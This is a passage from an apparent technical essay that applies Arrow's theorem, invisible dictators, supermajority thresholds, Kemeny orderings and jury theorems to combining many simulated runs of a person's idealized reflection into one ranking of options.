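The designer can only ever carry out finitely many runs, and a free ultrafilter treats every finite set as small. Even after a million runs, every overall ordering remains possible, because the ordering depends entirely on the runs she hasn't carried out. She could learn a lot from a million independent runs about how likely each ending is, but this rule doesn't use that information.

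She might try to complete the infinite profile herself. Suppose she has carried out ten runs and extends the list by repeating them, so that run 11 copies run 1, run 12 copies run 2, and so on. Grouping the runs by the last digit of their number gives ten classes, and exactly one of them is large, the same one in every profile. If it is the class containing 7, 17, 27 and so on, the overall ordering is always the ordering of run 7, so the invisible dictator of the infinite list becomes an ordinary dictator of the ten runs.

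She could instead give all the missing runs one fixed ordering. The rule would then return that ordering whatever the ten actual runs produced, which violates unanimity. No other way of filling the list can satisfy all the conditions, because filling the list and then applying the ultrafilter is itself a rule for combining ten orderings, and Arrow's theorem covers all such rules.

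## Runs weighted by probability, and the return of the impossibility

Under a free ultrafilter, the likeliest runs can have no effect on the outcome, because none of Arrow's conditions depends on how likely a run is. The obvious remedy is a *measure*, a function that gives each set of runs a size, here its total probability. We can then ask how large a coalition must be to decide the outcome.

Suppose each run takes its random numbers from an endless series of fair coin tosses. If we write heads as 1 and tails as 0, the series is a binary fraction, so every run corresponds to a point between 0 and 1. The probability of a set of runs is the length it covers. A single point has no length, so each run has probability zero. In the running example, the points from 0 to 0.40 might end in A over B over C, those from 0.40 to 0.75 in B over C over A, and the rest in C over A over B.

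Mathematicians call such a population *atomless*, meaning that any set with positive probability can be divided into smaller ones in any proportions. The economist Robert Aumann used an atomless population of traders in 1964 to study perfect competition. Litak (2018), in *Infinite Populations, Choice and Determinacy*, quotes his reasoning that each trader's influence should be negligible and that changing a function at one point does not change its integral.

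Some sets of points are too irregular to have a length, so we require the rule to handle only *measurable* profiles, in which the runs that prefer one option to another always have a definite total probability. We also want sets of probability zero to make no difference. *Generic Impossibility of Arrow's Impossibility Theorem* (Noguchi 2010) does this by applying unanimity and independence to "almost all" voters, meaning all except a set of measure zero. No single run can then be a dictator, so every such rule satisfies non-dictatorship, and the condition no longer protects Fred.

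### Decisive coalitions of any size

The proof that the decisive coalitions form an ultrafilter uses profiles with at most four groups of runs, so it also works for measurable profiles. We can divide the population of runs into n parts, each with probability 1/n. By the same argument as for the three repeating classes of runs, exactly one part is decisive.

If n is 1,000, some coalition of runs with a total probability of 0.001 determines the ranking of every pair of options, even when all the other runs disagree. We can make n as large as we like, so decisive coalitions can be arbitrarily small. *Arrow's theorem, many agents, and invisible dictators* turns this into an impossibility theorem by replacing non-dictatorship with *coalitional non-dictatorship*, which sets a minimum size for decisive coalitions. In an atomless population, no aggregation rule satisfies this condition together with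 unanimity and independence.

The theorem fits well with what happens in finite populations. Among n equally likely runs, Arrow's dictator has probability 1/n. This probability approaches zero as n grows, but there is a dictator at every n. Litak argues that results about infinite populations should be shown to be relevant to large finite ones, a requirement he calls the Hildenbrand criterion after the economist Werner Hildenbrand. Kirman and Sondermann's theorem meets this criterion, but they concluded that Fishburn's does not.

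Some of these rules use an ultrafilter for which the points from 0 to 1/2 form a large set, as do those from 0 to 1/4, from 0 to 1/8, and so on. Such a rule adopts whatever ordering the runs just above 0 share, which is A over B over C in the running example. If we reverse the line, so that the run at 0.1 trades places with the run at 0.9, every ending keeps its probability. But the runs just above 0 now end in C over A over B, so the result changes. *Smallness of Invisible Dictators* (Torres 2002) likewise describes the invisible dictator as the limit of ever smaller coalitions, and shows that in most cases of interest this description makes sense even without a measure.

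Fred's complaint is that an ordering he would almost certainly never reach may govern his life. This complaint does not depend on the word "dictatorship", which Litak finds preposterous when the "voters" are possible states of the world. The same could be said when they are possible runs.

A similar impossibility arises when the rule selects a single option instead of a complete ordering. For finitely many voters, the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem shows that if a rule can select any of three or more options and voters can never gain by misreporting their preferences, it has a dictator. According to *Consistent voting systems with a continuum of voters*, the corresponding rules for an atomless population have an invisible dictator. Preventing gains from misreporting matters less for runs, because the simulated Fred ordinarily has no reason to misreport where his run ended. The designer can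 therefore use a rule that would invite strategic voting in an election, unless Fred works out what his answer is for and adjusts it.

### Equal treatment by probability

A rule with a small decisive coalition treats coalitions of the same size unequally. If the population is divided into 1,000 parts of probability 0.001 and one part is decisive, the other 999 are not. *Anonymity in large societies* excludes this with an axiom that requires a rule to treat coalitions of equal measure alike. For runs, two profiles that give every ordering the same total probability must produce the same result. The result therefore depends only on the run distribution, which is what the designer should want when the labels on runs carry no information.

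The axiom contradicts Arrow's other conditions. If the population is divided into three parts, each with probability 1/3, any rule that satisfies unanimity and independence on all measurable profiles makes exactly one part decisive, but equal treatment requires the rule to make either all three decisive or none. This contradiction is the most direct form of the impossibility for runs, and it doesn't involve dictators.

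The argument requires enough coalitions of equal probability. If there were only three possible runs, with probabilities 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, no two coalitions would have the same probability, so requiring equal treatment would have no effect. Even a dictatorship of the least likely run would satisfy the requirement. *Anonymity in large societies* therefore presents the axiom as the natural extension of anonymity only when the population has many coalitions with the same measure, as an atomless population always does.

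We could instead compare coalitions by *cardinality*. Two sets have the same cardinality if we can pair off their members one to one. Mihara (1997), in *Anonymity and Neutrality in Arrow's Theorem with Restricted Coalition Algebras*, uses ordinary anonymity, which requires the social ordering to stay the same under any exchange of orderings among voters, and limits the profiles to those that a planner can observe. In an infinite population, anonymity conflicts with unanimity and independence exactly when the planner can observe some coalition with the same cardinality as its complement.

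Such a coalition causes a conflict when all its members prefer A to B and everyone else prefers B to A. Either the coalition or its complement is large, and the large side's preferred option wins. If the two sides exchange orderings, the other option wins, which violates anonymity. If no such coalition exists, one side of every observable division has strictly more members than the other, and a rule that always follows the larger side satisfies all three conditions.

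The exception is of little use to Fred's designer. For points on a line, it arises, for example, when the only observable coalitions are countable sets, whose members we can list as 1, 2, 3 and so on, and their complements. All but countably many of Fred's runs must then end in the same ordering. A countable set of points has probability zero, so a run would reach that ordering with probability one, and there would be nothing to aggregate. Mihara also considers the social choice problem trivial in such cases. He shows that neutrality, the equal treatment of options, is compatible with unanimity and independence, so the conflict comes from treating the runs equally.

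Cardinality is a poor measure of size for runs. There are as many points between 0 and 0.001 as between 0.001 and 1, so a rule based on cardinality alone could not distinguish a coalition with a probability of 0.1 per cent from one with a probability of 99.9 per cent.

### Majorities in an endless list

The same difficulty appears in an endless numbered list of voters, even with only two options. *May's Theorem with an Infinite Population* (Fey 2002) compares three versions of anonymity. Under the strongest, no rearrangement of the ballots may change the result. Any list with infinitely many votes for each side can be rearranged into any other such list, so a rule that also treats the two options alike must declare a tie even when only every millionth voter supports A.

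The weakest version allows only rearrangements of finitely many ballots, and is too weak to exclude rules based on free ultrafilters. Fey measures a coalition by its *density*, the share of the first n voters who belong to it, in the limit as n grows. A coalition of every third voter, for example, has density 1/3.

Fey settles on an intermediate version, *bounded anonymity*. It allows a rearrangement if the share of the first n ballots that move past position n shrinks to zero as n grows. Neighbours may exchange ballots all along the list, but the ballots of every third voter may not be moved to fill the positions of the other two thirds. Fey then considers rules that satisfy bounded anonymity, treat the two options alike, and never let extra support harm an option. If the supporters of A have a density, such a rule either requires a fixed share of the votes for victory or declares a tie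 whenever both sides have infinitely many supporters. If the rule must also break a tie when a positive share of voters changes sides, the only possibility is simple majority by density.

This result suits independent runs because, by the law of large numbers, with probability 1 the density of runs that rank A above B exists and equals the probability of that ranking. Bounded anonymity then leads to the same conclusion as equal treatment by measure, that only the distribution of runs matters.

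The density may not exist if the numbering of the runs has a meaning. Suppose run n simulates n years of reflection, and Fred favours A after 2 years, after 5 to 8 years, after 17 to 32 years, and so on in ever longer phases, a set of numbers Fey uses as an example. The share of runs in favour of A keeps swinging between one third and two thirds as more runs are counted, so no density exists to compare with a majority threshold. Fey also shows that his conditions do not determine a unique way to extend a density rule to such cases.

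The success with two options does not carry over to three. Fred's three endings produce the same cycle under majority by density as under pairwise majority.

### The limit rule

The limit rule in *Social Choice with Infinite Populations*, which replaces independence with continuity, does not restore equal treatment either. When the numbered preferences have no limit, the accumulation point the rule selects generally depends on their order. For example, if the preferences alternate between two directions, both directions are accumulation points, and the rule selects one according to whether the ultrafilter contains the set of odd positions or the set of even positions.

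With a finite list, the same method would select the last voter's preference, making that voter a dictator. An infinite list has no last voter, but the rule is still a limit of dictatorships. For any number T, the voters after T control the result. If the voters' sizes add up to a finite total, the controlling coalitions can therefore again be arbitrarily small.

The limit rule does have an advantage when the order of the runs is meaningful. In one of the paper's examples, every voter in the list prefers x to y, but their preferences converge to indifference between the two. A rule based on decisive coalitions ranks x above y because every voter does, while the limit rule ranks them equally. If each run simulates longer reflection than the last, and Fred's preference for x fades towards indifference, a tie seems to better describe where he is heading. Independent runs of equal length have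 nothing to converge to, and their order is arbitrary.

### A verdict with no probability

The impossibility also returns if we assume nothing about equal treatment and require only that the rule's verdict have a probability. As shown earlier, the verdict of a free ultrafilter has no probability when independent runs split evenly between A and B. Majority by density avoids this problem because, as Fey notes, a random list of votes produces a tie with probability one.

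The difficulty also arises when the split is uneven. In the running example, a run ranks B above A with probability 0.35. The chance that the set of runs ranking B above A is large would again have to be 0 or 1, because no finite set of runs affects whether it is large, and we can rule out both values.

Give each run an additional random number between 0 and 1. Let X be the set of runs whose number is below 0.35, Y the set from 0.35 to 0.70, and Z the set above 0.65. Each run has a probability of 0.35 of belonging to any given one of these sets, independently of the other runs. Each set therefore has the same chance of being large as the set of runs that rank B above A.

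If that chance were 1, X and Y would almost certainly both be large, which is impossible because they have no runs in common. If it were 0, X, Y and Z would almost certainly all be small, which is impossible because together they contain every run, so at least one must be large. The chance therefore does not exist. A similar argument works for any probability strictly between 0 and 1.

So a rule for an infinite list of independent runs must be an ordinary dictatorship if it satisfies unrestricted domain, unanimity and independence, and its verdicts always have probabilities.

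Aumann, whom Litak quotes, called sets without a measure "extremely pathological" and thought them unlikely to occur in an economic model. Yet a rule that depends only on the run distribution can still be pathological, so the designer has to exclude pathological rules separately. *Good election rules with more than three candidates are Borda* (2024) studies infinite electorates under a weaker independence condition, which lets the comparison of two options also depend on how many others each voter ranks between them. Under this condition, a measurable rule that depends only on the distribution of orderings and treats the options alike must be a version of the Borda count. Without measurability, there are strange counterexamples. A companion paper, *Non-Borda elections under relaxed IIA conditions* (2024), also uses the axiom of choice to obtain rules that are far from Borda.

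### Ranking only what almost all runs agree on

If the designer wants to keep independence and equal treatment, she can give up completeness. She ranks one option above another only if the runs that rank it higher have a total probability of 1, and leaves every other pair unranked. This rule works for all measurable profiles and satisfies unanimity and independence. It treats coalitions of equal probability alike because it depends only on their probabilities. Its rankings are transitive because if almost all runs rank A above B and almost all rank B above C, then almost all do both, and so rank A above C.

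The decisive coalitions no longer form an ultrafilter, because a coalition and its complement can now both be small, in which case neither settles anything. They still obey the other laws, so they form a *filter*. Noguchi credits Bengt Hansson (1976) with showing that filters also arise if the overall ranking stays complete but only its strict part has to be transitive. The designer could therefore call every unranked pair a tie, but she would have to accept that A may tie with B and B with C even though A beats C.

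In the running example this rule ranks nothing, because the largest agreement on any pair is only 0.75. It does better if all three endings of Fred's reflection put a fourth option D last. It then ranks A, B and C above D but doesn't rank those three against each other. A system that followed the rule would avoid D and keep the other options open, much as Yudkowsky advised.

Like Binder's modified intersection rule, this one lets a very rare ending prevent a ranking. The requirement cannot be relaxed to 99 per cent if the strict ranking is to be transitive. If one coalition with probability 0.99 were decisive, equal treatment would make every coalition of that size decisive. Divide the population into 100 parts with probability 0.01 each. Leaving out any one part would then give a decisive coalition. When the strict ranking is transitive, the overlap of two decisive coalitions is also decisive,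 so the overlap of all 100 would have to be decisive, but it is empty. The same argument works for any required share below 1.

The designer also cannot verify a probability of exactly 1, because a rare outcome that disagrees with the others may never appear in the runs she carries out. In practice she will have to accept a threshold below unanimity and give up transitivity as well.

### Requiring a large majority

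A supermajority rule ranks one option above another if the runs that rank it higher have more than a fixed share of the probability. If that share is high enough, the resulting ranking has no cycles, though it may not be transitive. With m options, requiring more than (m − 1)/m of the probability is enough.

If m options formed a cycle, with A beating B, B beating C, and so on back to A, more than (m − 1)/m of the probability would support each verdict, so less than 1/m would fail to support it. Since there are m verdicts, the runs that fail to support at least one of them would have a total probability below 1. Some runs would therefore support every verdict. But those runs would have to rank the options in a cycle, which no ordering does. The same argument rules out shorter cycles, because they have fewer verdicts for the runs to oppose.

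No lower threshold would rule out cycles for every distribution. If m endings each have probability 1/m and rank the m options in the same cyclic order, each starting from a different option, every verdict in the cycle has support of exactly (m − 1)/m. For three options, the limit is two thirds. The table below applies various thresholds to the running example.

| Required share | Rankings that result | Options that nothing beats |
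|---|---|---|
| More than 50% | A over B, B over C, C over A | None |
| More than 62% | A over B, B over C | A |
| More than two thirds | B over C | A and B |
| 100% | None | A, B and C |

At a threshold of 62 per cent, the cycle disappears and A is the only unbeaten option. This depends on the probabilities, because three endings with a third of the probability each would still produce a cycle at that threshold. The ranking also isn't transitive, because A beats B and B beats C, but A does not beat C. C is favoured over A by 60 per cent of the probability, just below the threshold.

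Above two thirds, only the ranking of B over C remains. The system must not choose C while B is available, but the rule doesn't rank A against B. The designer can keep both options open or choose between them in some other way, such as a random draw. The rule gives more guidance than unanimity does, and it doesn't overrule any agreement larger than two thirds.

The guarantee against cycles also holds in a finite sample, since the argument works for any shares of runs. But the rankings may vary between samples when a probability is close to the threshold. The probability that a run ranks A above B is 0.65. With 101 runs, more than two thirds will rank A above B about one time in three, and the designer will then rank A above B although the full distribution would leave the pair unranked. With 10,000 runs, this would happen only about 0.02% of the time.

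Supermajority rules become less useful as the number of options grows. The required share is above 90 per cent for ten options and above 99 per cent for a hundred. With enough options, the designer can again rank only what nearly all runs agree on.

### Endings spread around a centre

A lower threshold can work for any number of options if the designer gives up unrestricted domain. In 1988 the economists Andrew Caplin and Barry Nalebuff found conditions under which requiring a 64 per cent majority guarantees an unbeaten option. They represent the options as points in a space with one or more dimensions, such as how much of his income and how much of his time Fred gives away. Each voter has an ideal point and prefers options closer to it. The ideal points must fill a region without gaps or dents, and their density must be concave, which roughly means that it rises towards a single peak and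 has no long, thin tail.

Under these conditions, no option can win 64 per cent or more of the vote against the average of all the ideal points. A straight boundary halfway between the average and any other option separates the voters who prefer one from those who prefer the other. Because the average lies on its own side of this boundary, the share of voters on the opposite side is at most 1 − 1/e, or about 63.2 per cent, however many dimensions there are. For example, if the ideal points fill a triangle evenly, a line through the average parallel to one side leaves 5/9 of the area towards that side and 4/9 towards the opposite corner. An option a short distance from the average, directly towards that side, could therefore win nearly 56 per cent of the vote.

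Fred's three endings do not satisfy the conditions. If his ideal points filled a region without gaps, some runs would also produce orderings between these three, such as B over A over C, which differs from A over B over C only in the order of A and B.

The theorem plausibly applies when runs differ mainly in degree, so that most end near a common view and fewer end further away. It applies much less plausibly when reflection can convert Fred to one of several rival doctrines, because his ideal points then form separate clusters. If three equal clusters sit at the corners of an equilateral triangle, moving an option from the average point towards the middle of one side brings it closer to two of the corners. Two thirds of the runs, which is more than 64 per cent, then prefer it to the average point.

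Separate clusters also make the average a worse compromise. When the ideal points fill a region without gaps, some runs end very close to the average, so Fred might reach that position himself. But the average of three doctrines may be a position that no amount of reflection would lead him to accept.

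## Runs as noisy evidence, and the case against independence

Averaging rival doctrines and ranking only what nearly all runs support are both ways to accommodate every ending. A statistician might instead treat the endings as readings from an imperfect instrument. If Fred has one true ordering of the options and each run reproduces it with some errors, the designer has to estimate that ordering rather than reconcile the runs. To do this, she mainly needs a sound account of how the errors arise.

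### From juries to orderings

For two options, Condorcet supplied such an account. His jury theorem assumes that one option is better, that each voter picks it with the same probability p, strictly between one half and 1, and that voters err independently. If the number of voters is kept odd, the probability that the majority is right rises with that number and approaches 1. Mossel (2020) notes in *Probabilistic Aspects of Voting, Intransitivity and Manipulation* that the approach to 1 follows from the law of large numbers, which mathematicians already knew in 1785, so Condorcet's contribution was to show that the probability rises steadily. If each run ranks A and B correctly with probability 0.6, a majority of 101 runs does so about 98 per cent of the time.

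The economist Peyton Young reasons in the other direction, from the votes to the truth. In an example from Young (1994), *Optimal Group Decisions*, 55 of 100 voters choose A, 45 choose B, and each voter is right with probability 0.6. Forty-five votes on each side cancel out, and each of the remaining ten contributes a factor of 0.6/0.4 = 1.5, so this split is about 58 times as probable if A is better as it is if B is better. If both answers were equally likely beforehand, there is about a 98 per cent chance that A is right. Only the margin matters, so 55 runs against 45 are as strong evidence as ten against none. When the designer knows that some runs are more reliable than others, the best weight for each is log(p/(1 − p)), where p is its probability of being right. A run that is right 90 per cent of the time gets about 5.4 times the weight of one that is right 60 per cent.

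With three or more options, Condorcet assumed that each voter judges every pair separately and gets each one right with the same probability p. An ordering's *support* is the number of runs that agree with it on each pair of options, added up over all pairs. If an ordering with support s out of M pairwise verdicts is the true one, the probability of the observed verdicts is proportional to pˢ(1 − p)ᴹ⁻ˢ. Since p is greater than 1 − p, the ordering with the most support is the most likely to be true. Condorcet got the right answer for three options but, according to Young, became confused about larger numbers, where the same argument works. The mathematician John Kemeny proposed the same rule in 1959 for a different purpose, and the winning ordering is now usually called the *Kemeny ordering*.

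In the running example, the six possible orderings have the following support per run.

| Ordering | Pairs on which an average run agrees |
|---|---|
| A over B over C | 0.65 + 0.75 + 0.40 = 1.80 |
| B over C over A | 0.75 + 0.60 + 0.35 = 1.70 |
| C over A over B | 0.60 + 0.65 + 0.25 = 1.50 |
| B over A over C | 0.35 + 0.40 + 0.75 = 1.50 |
| A over C over B | 0.40 + 0.25 + 0.65 = 1.30 |
| C over B over A | 0.25 + 0.35 + 0.60 = 1.20 |

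The ranking A over B over C wins, breaking the cycle at its smallest majority, the 0.60 for C over A. With 100 runs in these proportions, its support is 180 and the runner-up's is 170, so at p = 0.6 it is again about 58 times as likely as the runner-up.

In Condorcet's model, a voter who judges each of three pairs separately produces a cycle with probability p(1 − p), or 24 per cent at p = 0.6. A run, however, always ends in an ordering. We can correct this mismatch by discarding the cyclic sets of verdicts. This does not affect the result, because cycles are equally likely whichever ordering is true.

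A system that will act only on its first choice needs to identify the best option more than the whole ordering, and the option most likely to be best may not come first in the most likely ordering. The probability that A is best is the sum of the probabilities of the two orderings that put A first. With the same 100 runs, A is most likely to be best unless p is below about 0.505. When the runs are that close to chance, B, the Borda count winner, is most likely to be best.

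### Why an estimator breaks independence

Suppose B becomes unavailable and the designer deletes it from every run's ranking. C then beats A with 0.60, even though the Kemeny ordering of all three options put A above C.

Strictly, Arrow's independence condition compares two profiles over the same options, but the Kemeny rule fails that test too. If B moves to the bottom of every run's ranking and nothing else changes, the endings are A over C over B with probability 0.40 and C over A over B with probability 0.60, and the Kemeny ordering is C over A over B. The order of A and C is the same as before in every run, but it has changed in the overall ranking.

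An estimator ought to behave like this, because comparisons with B are evidence about A and C. If A truly ranks above B, and B above C, then A must rank above C. In the same 100 runs, with p = 0.6, the direct comparison favors C over A by 60 to 40, which alone gives odds of about 3,300 to 1 that C ranks above A. The comparisons with B split 65 to 35 and 75 to 25, and including them changes the odds to about 58 to 1 that A ranks above C. A designer who required independence would have to ignore two thirds of her data. Moving B to the bottom of every ranking removes this indirect evidence for A over C, so her estimate should change.

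Condorcet made an early case for independence. In an example that Young retells, 81 voters rank Peter, Paul and Jack. Peter beats Paul by 41 to 40 and Jack by 60 to 21, but the Borda count puts Paul first, with 109 points to Peter's 101. Condorcet objected that the Borda count uses comparisons with Jack to judge between Peter and Paul. The Kemeny rule avoids this problem here because it returns the majority ordering whenever the majority verdicts form one. Ties aside, third options can affect how it ranks a pair only when the majority verdicts contain a cycle.

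Young shows that the rule also satisfies a weaker condition, *local independence*. If some options are adjacent in the overall ordering, deleting all the others must not change their order. The Borda count fails this condition in the running example, where it ranks B over A over C. If the designer deletes C, A beats B by 0.65 to 0.35. The Kemeny rule puts A above B with or without C. Deleting B doesn't violate local independence, because A and C are not adjacent in the Kemeny ordering, A over B over C.

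According to Young, the Kemeny rule is the only rule with this property that also treats voters alike, treats options alike, respects unanimity and satisfies *reinforcement*. Reinforcement means that if two separate groups arrive at the same ordering, so do the two groups combined. This is an attractive condition for runs. If one set of ten runs today and another set of ten tomorrow both yield A over B over C, it would be strange for all twenty together to yield something else.

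All of this assumes that runs are equally reliable about every pair. *Maximum likelihood approach to vote aggregation with variable probabilities* drops the assumption, and the most likely ordering may then differ from Kemeny's. The resulting rule still treats all voters alike and all options alike, but it fails even local independence, and it may reject an option that beats every other by a majority. Small differences in reliability can change the most likely ordering. If Fred's runs are right 65 per cent of the time about A and C, and 60 per cent about the other two pairs, the most likely ordering becomes B over C over A.

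### What independence protects

Young gives two practical reasons for wanting independence when the inputs are votes. Without it, people can manipulate the outcome by introducing options, and an electorate cannot choose sensibly from a short list unless it also considers everything that might have been on the list. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy adds that rules that violate independence are potentially vulnerable to strategic voting.

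Mossel gives an example of strategic voting under the Borda count. One voter ranks A over B over C over D, and another ranks C over A over D over B. A wins with five points to C's four. If the second voter pretends to rank C over D over B over A, A drops to three points and C wins.

The Fred in one run could do the same only if he knew how the other runs had ended, and he doesn't if the runs are independent. But even jurors who all want the correct verdict may gain by voting against their own judgment, because a vote matters only when the other votes are evenly split, and that split is itself evidence. A simulated Fred who guessed that he was one of 101 could reason like this. The designer can make this reasoning unlikely by asking each run only for its conclusion and giving it no information about the rule.

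The danger of extra options does not disappear in the same way, because the designer chooses which options to list. If she gives the runs options A, B and C, A finishes above C, but if she leaves B out, C finishes above A. This reversal also violates the independence criterion that lukeprog proposed for extrapolated volition, which says that adding an option must not change the ranking of the existing ones. She can protect Fred by fixing the list before the first run, just as she fixes the number of runs and the seeds.

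An estimate from a short list is legitimate, though less well informed. No list can contain everything Fred might do, so any estimate uses only part of the possible evidence. Once the designer has estimated an ordering of A, B and C, she should keep it if B becomes unavailable, because the loss of B gives her no new evidence about A and C. The system then follows the same ordering whichever options remain.

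### Random orderings and the frequency of cycles

If cycles were very rare, the designer could keep independence with few problems by using pairwise majority. Arrow's theorem doesn't specify how often cycles occur. One way to estimate their frequency is to assume that each voter picks one of the six strict orderings of three options at random, independently of the other voters.

Under this assumption, the probability of a cycle in pairwise majority voting approaches 1 − 3 arccos(−1/3)/(2π), or 8.77 per cent, as the number of voters grows. Mossel traces this calculation to Georges-Théodule Guilbaud in 1952. The figure can be derived from the three contests A against B, B against C and C against A, where a result is "forward" if the first-named option wins and "backward" otherwise. A cycle occurs when all three results are forward or all three are backward. In a single random ordering, two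 given results match with probability 1/3. For the majorities of a very large group, the central limit theorem gives a probability of 1 − arccos(−1/3)/π, or about 0.392. There are three matching pairs of results if a cycle occurs and one otherwise, so if c is the probability of a cycle, the expected number of matching pairs is 1 + 2c. This number also equals 3 × 0.392, so c is about 0.088.

Could a cleverer rule that satisfies independence do better? Gil Kalai gave the first general answer in 2002, for three options and for balanced rules, which put each option above each other one exactly half the time. Mossel (2009), in *A Quantitative Arrow Theorem*, restates it: there is a constant K such that, if such a rule produces a cycle with probability less than ε, it agrees with some dictatorship on all but a share Kε of profiles. ("Dictatorship" here includes always reversing one voter's ranking.)

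Mossel removed the requirement of balance and allowed any number of options. His theorem covers rules that satisfy independence, differ from every dictatorship with probability at least ε, and rank each option above each other option with probability at least ε. Such a rule produces intransitive results with probability at least δ, which does not shrink as the number of voters grows. His δ was very small, exp(−C/ε²¹) for some constant C. With ε = 0.1, the exponent is −C times 10²¹. Keller (2010) improved the bound to Cε³ in *A Tight Quantitative Version of Arrow's Impossibility Theorem*, which is the best possible apart from logarithmic factors.

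Mossel also reports that, among balanced rules in which no single voter has much influence, majority rule makes cycles least likely. This matters when runs deserve equal treatment. If orderings were uniformly random and there were many runs, a designer who wanted independence and gave every run the same small influence could not get the chance of a cycle much below 8.77 per cent without favouring some options over others.

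However, uniform randomness is a poor model of runs. It implies that Fred's reflection is equally likely to end in any ordering, so the result would reveal nothing about him. Mossel's extension to other distributions doesn't help much, because it still requires every ordering to be as probable as its reverse. Fred's distribution violates this, since A over B over C has probability 0.40 and C over B over A never occurs.

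The 8.77 per cent figure depends on every pair being evenly split in the underlying distribution, so that chance settles each majority however many voters there are. The Stanford Encyclopedia notes that even small systematic departures from uniformity can make cycles much rarer. Suppose A over B over C has probability 0.20 and the other five orderings have 0.16 each. A then beats B, B beats C and A beats C with only 52 per cent each, but with 10,001 runs the probability of a cycle is below one in 10,000.

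### Errors that more runs cannot remove

A cycle that persists in a large sample is evidence against the idea that runs measure one ordering. Under Condorcet's model, more than half of the runs should rank each pair correctly. If Fred's true ordering were A over B over C, most runs would rank A above C. In the example only 40 per cent do, and a few thousand runs would be enough to rule out chance as the explanation.

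The Kemeny formula nevertheless gives its top ranking higher odds as the runs accumulate. At p = 0.6, the odds of the ranking A over B over C against the runner-up are 58 to 1 with 100 runs and about 4 × 10¹⁷ to 1 with 1,000. These odds are correct only if the model is correct, and the same data have refuted it.

The errors also don't fit the model, under which small mistakes are more common than large ones. If the truth is A over B over C, then B over A over C, which gets one pair wrong, should occur more often than B over C over A, which gets two wrong. In the example, the first never occurs and the second has probability 0.35. Fred's runs look more like three settled outlooks than noisy readings of a single ordering.

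The designer could still assume a true ordering by supposing that most runs are mistaken about one particular pair. If reflection systematically overrates C against A, the true ordering would be A over B over C. But the data fit equally well if it overrates A against B, which would make the ordering B over C over A, or B against C, which would make it C over A over B. The Kemeny rule reverses the smallest majority. That is sensible if small systematic errors are more common than large ones, but the designer cannot confirm this from the runs.

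A bias that affects every pair consistently may leave no visible sign. The jury theorem works in reverse for voters who are right less than half the time. If each run is right about A and B with probability 0.4, a majority of 101 runs is wrong about 98 per cent of the time. The Stanford Encyclopedia describes a less extreme case, in which jurors all rely on the same evidence. As the jury grows, its reliability approaches, at best, the probability that the evidence isn't misleading. Fred's runs all share one snapshot and one procedure. If there is a 10 per cent chance that the procedure misleads most runs about some question, no number of runs can make the majority more than 90 per cent reliable on it.

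Unanimity can even be a sign that the procedure is flawed. Suppose the procedure has a 0.95 probability of being sound, in which case each run independently ranks A and B correctly with probability 0.6. Otherwise, it has a flaw that leads every run to the wrong answer. The designer carries out ten runs, and they all agree. Ten sound runs would all be right only about 0.6 per cent of the time, so a flaw is the likelier explanation, and the unanimous answer is only about 10 per cent likely to be correct. If each sound run were right 99 per cent of the time, the unanimous answer would be about 94.5 per cent likely to be correct. The designer should trust unanimity on a question where she had good reason to expect it, and look for a common cause where runs usually disagree.

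The designer is unlikely to learn how reliable the runs are by counting them. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia, Franz Dietrich has argued that nobody can have evidence for both of the jury theorem's assumptions, independence and competence, at once, even when both are true. Fresh random seeds and a common snapshot can make the runs independent given the procedure, but to check their competence, the designer would need to know Fred's true ordering from another source.

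### Whether reflection finds values or makes them

There may be no true ordering to know. *On the limits of idealized values*, by the philosopher Joe Carlsmith, discusses this problem for the view that what is valuable for a person is whatever an idealized version of that person would value. The result of idealization is then supposed to *constitute* the truth about the person's values, so nobody can choose between procedures by asking which one tracks that truth more accurately.

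One of his examples is an altruist who learns that reading a certain novel would turn him into an egoist. The novel contains no falsehoods and no direct logical errors. He could regard it as brainwashing or as showing him a more compelling way of life, and after reading it he would take the second view. Suppose half of his runs include the novel. A statistician can report how the runs divide, but she must know whether the novel is a source of error before she can correct for it.

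This also makes shared bias harder to define. Carlsmith imagines an idea so infectious that every idealized version of him comes to accept it, whatever precautions they take, even though it is in some sense wrong. He doubts that the view offers a way to distinguish such an idea from the truth about his values. To call all the runs biased, the designer needs a standard that does not come from the runs, such as Fred's present attitudes, which idealization was meant to improve on.

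Still, some disagreements between runs are plainly due to error. Carlsmith describes Alfred, who wants his puppy to be happy and doesn't know that it is a simple robot without consciousness. A run in which Alfred never finds out contains a mistake by his own standards, so it makes sense to pool it with better-informed runs. There is also an answer to find if Fred is already committed to a definite way of working out his values, even if nobody has computed the answer yet.

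Carlsmith doubts that most people are committed to anything so definite. How someone chooses to reflect might depend on the weather, on breakfast or on the order in which they read certain books, and full information might not settle a conflict between two things they value for their own sake. Carlsmith concludes that a person must at some point choose, and that this choice creates values. When a friend was distressed that his idealized self might turn out to be a villain like Voldemort, Carlsmith replied that the friend was free to reject that self.

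The Kemeny ordering is also useful on this view. Kemeny himself was looking for a good compromise, and he measured the distance between two orderings by the number of pairs they rank differently. His ordering is a median, which means it has the smallest total distance to the voters' orderings. Young prefers this to the mean, which minimizes the sum of the squared distances and so gives extreme opinions more weight. In one of Young's examples, 21 of 41 voters rank A over B over C. The median is the same ordering, but the mean is B over A over C, because 11 voters rank the three in exactly the opposite order to the majority.

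So a designer who believes in a true ordering and one who only wants a compromise can use the same rule on the full list of options, but they have reason to choose differently when B becomes unavailable. For the first, the comparisons with B are still evidence that A ranks above C, so the system should choose A. The second has no fact about A and C to estimate. She overruled the 60 per cent of runs that favour C only because a complete ordering had to overrule some majority. Without B there is no cycle, so she has good reason to choose C. The case for breaking independence is therefore much stronger if reflection discovers values than if it creates them.

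The designer can narrow the question by looking at why runs disagree. If some runs relied on false beliefs, she can correct those beliefs and run them again. If the disagreement then disappears, it was due to error. If runs that share the same facts still disagree, the case for a hidden true answer is weaker, but not eliminated, because the runs may have reasoned badly.

Agreement among runs also has some authority even if there is no true ordering. Carlsmith thinks it unlikely that many of his idealized selves would devote their lives to maximizing helium or eating bricks. If all the plausible ones reject such a life, he can reasonably call it a mistake for him, even though they disagree about much else. This supports unanimity as a condition on runs, provided no common flaw explains the agreement.

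### Strength of preference across runs

Adding strengths of preference to the runs' orderings can avoid Arrow's theorem, but only if those strengths can be compared across runs in some way. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that Amartya Sen extended Arrow's result in 1970 to voters who have numerical utilities, each on a separate scale. Non-dictatorial rules become possible if we can compare the size of voters' gains and losses, their levels of welfare, or at least whether each is above or below a common zero.

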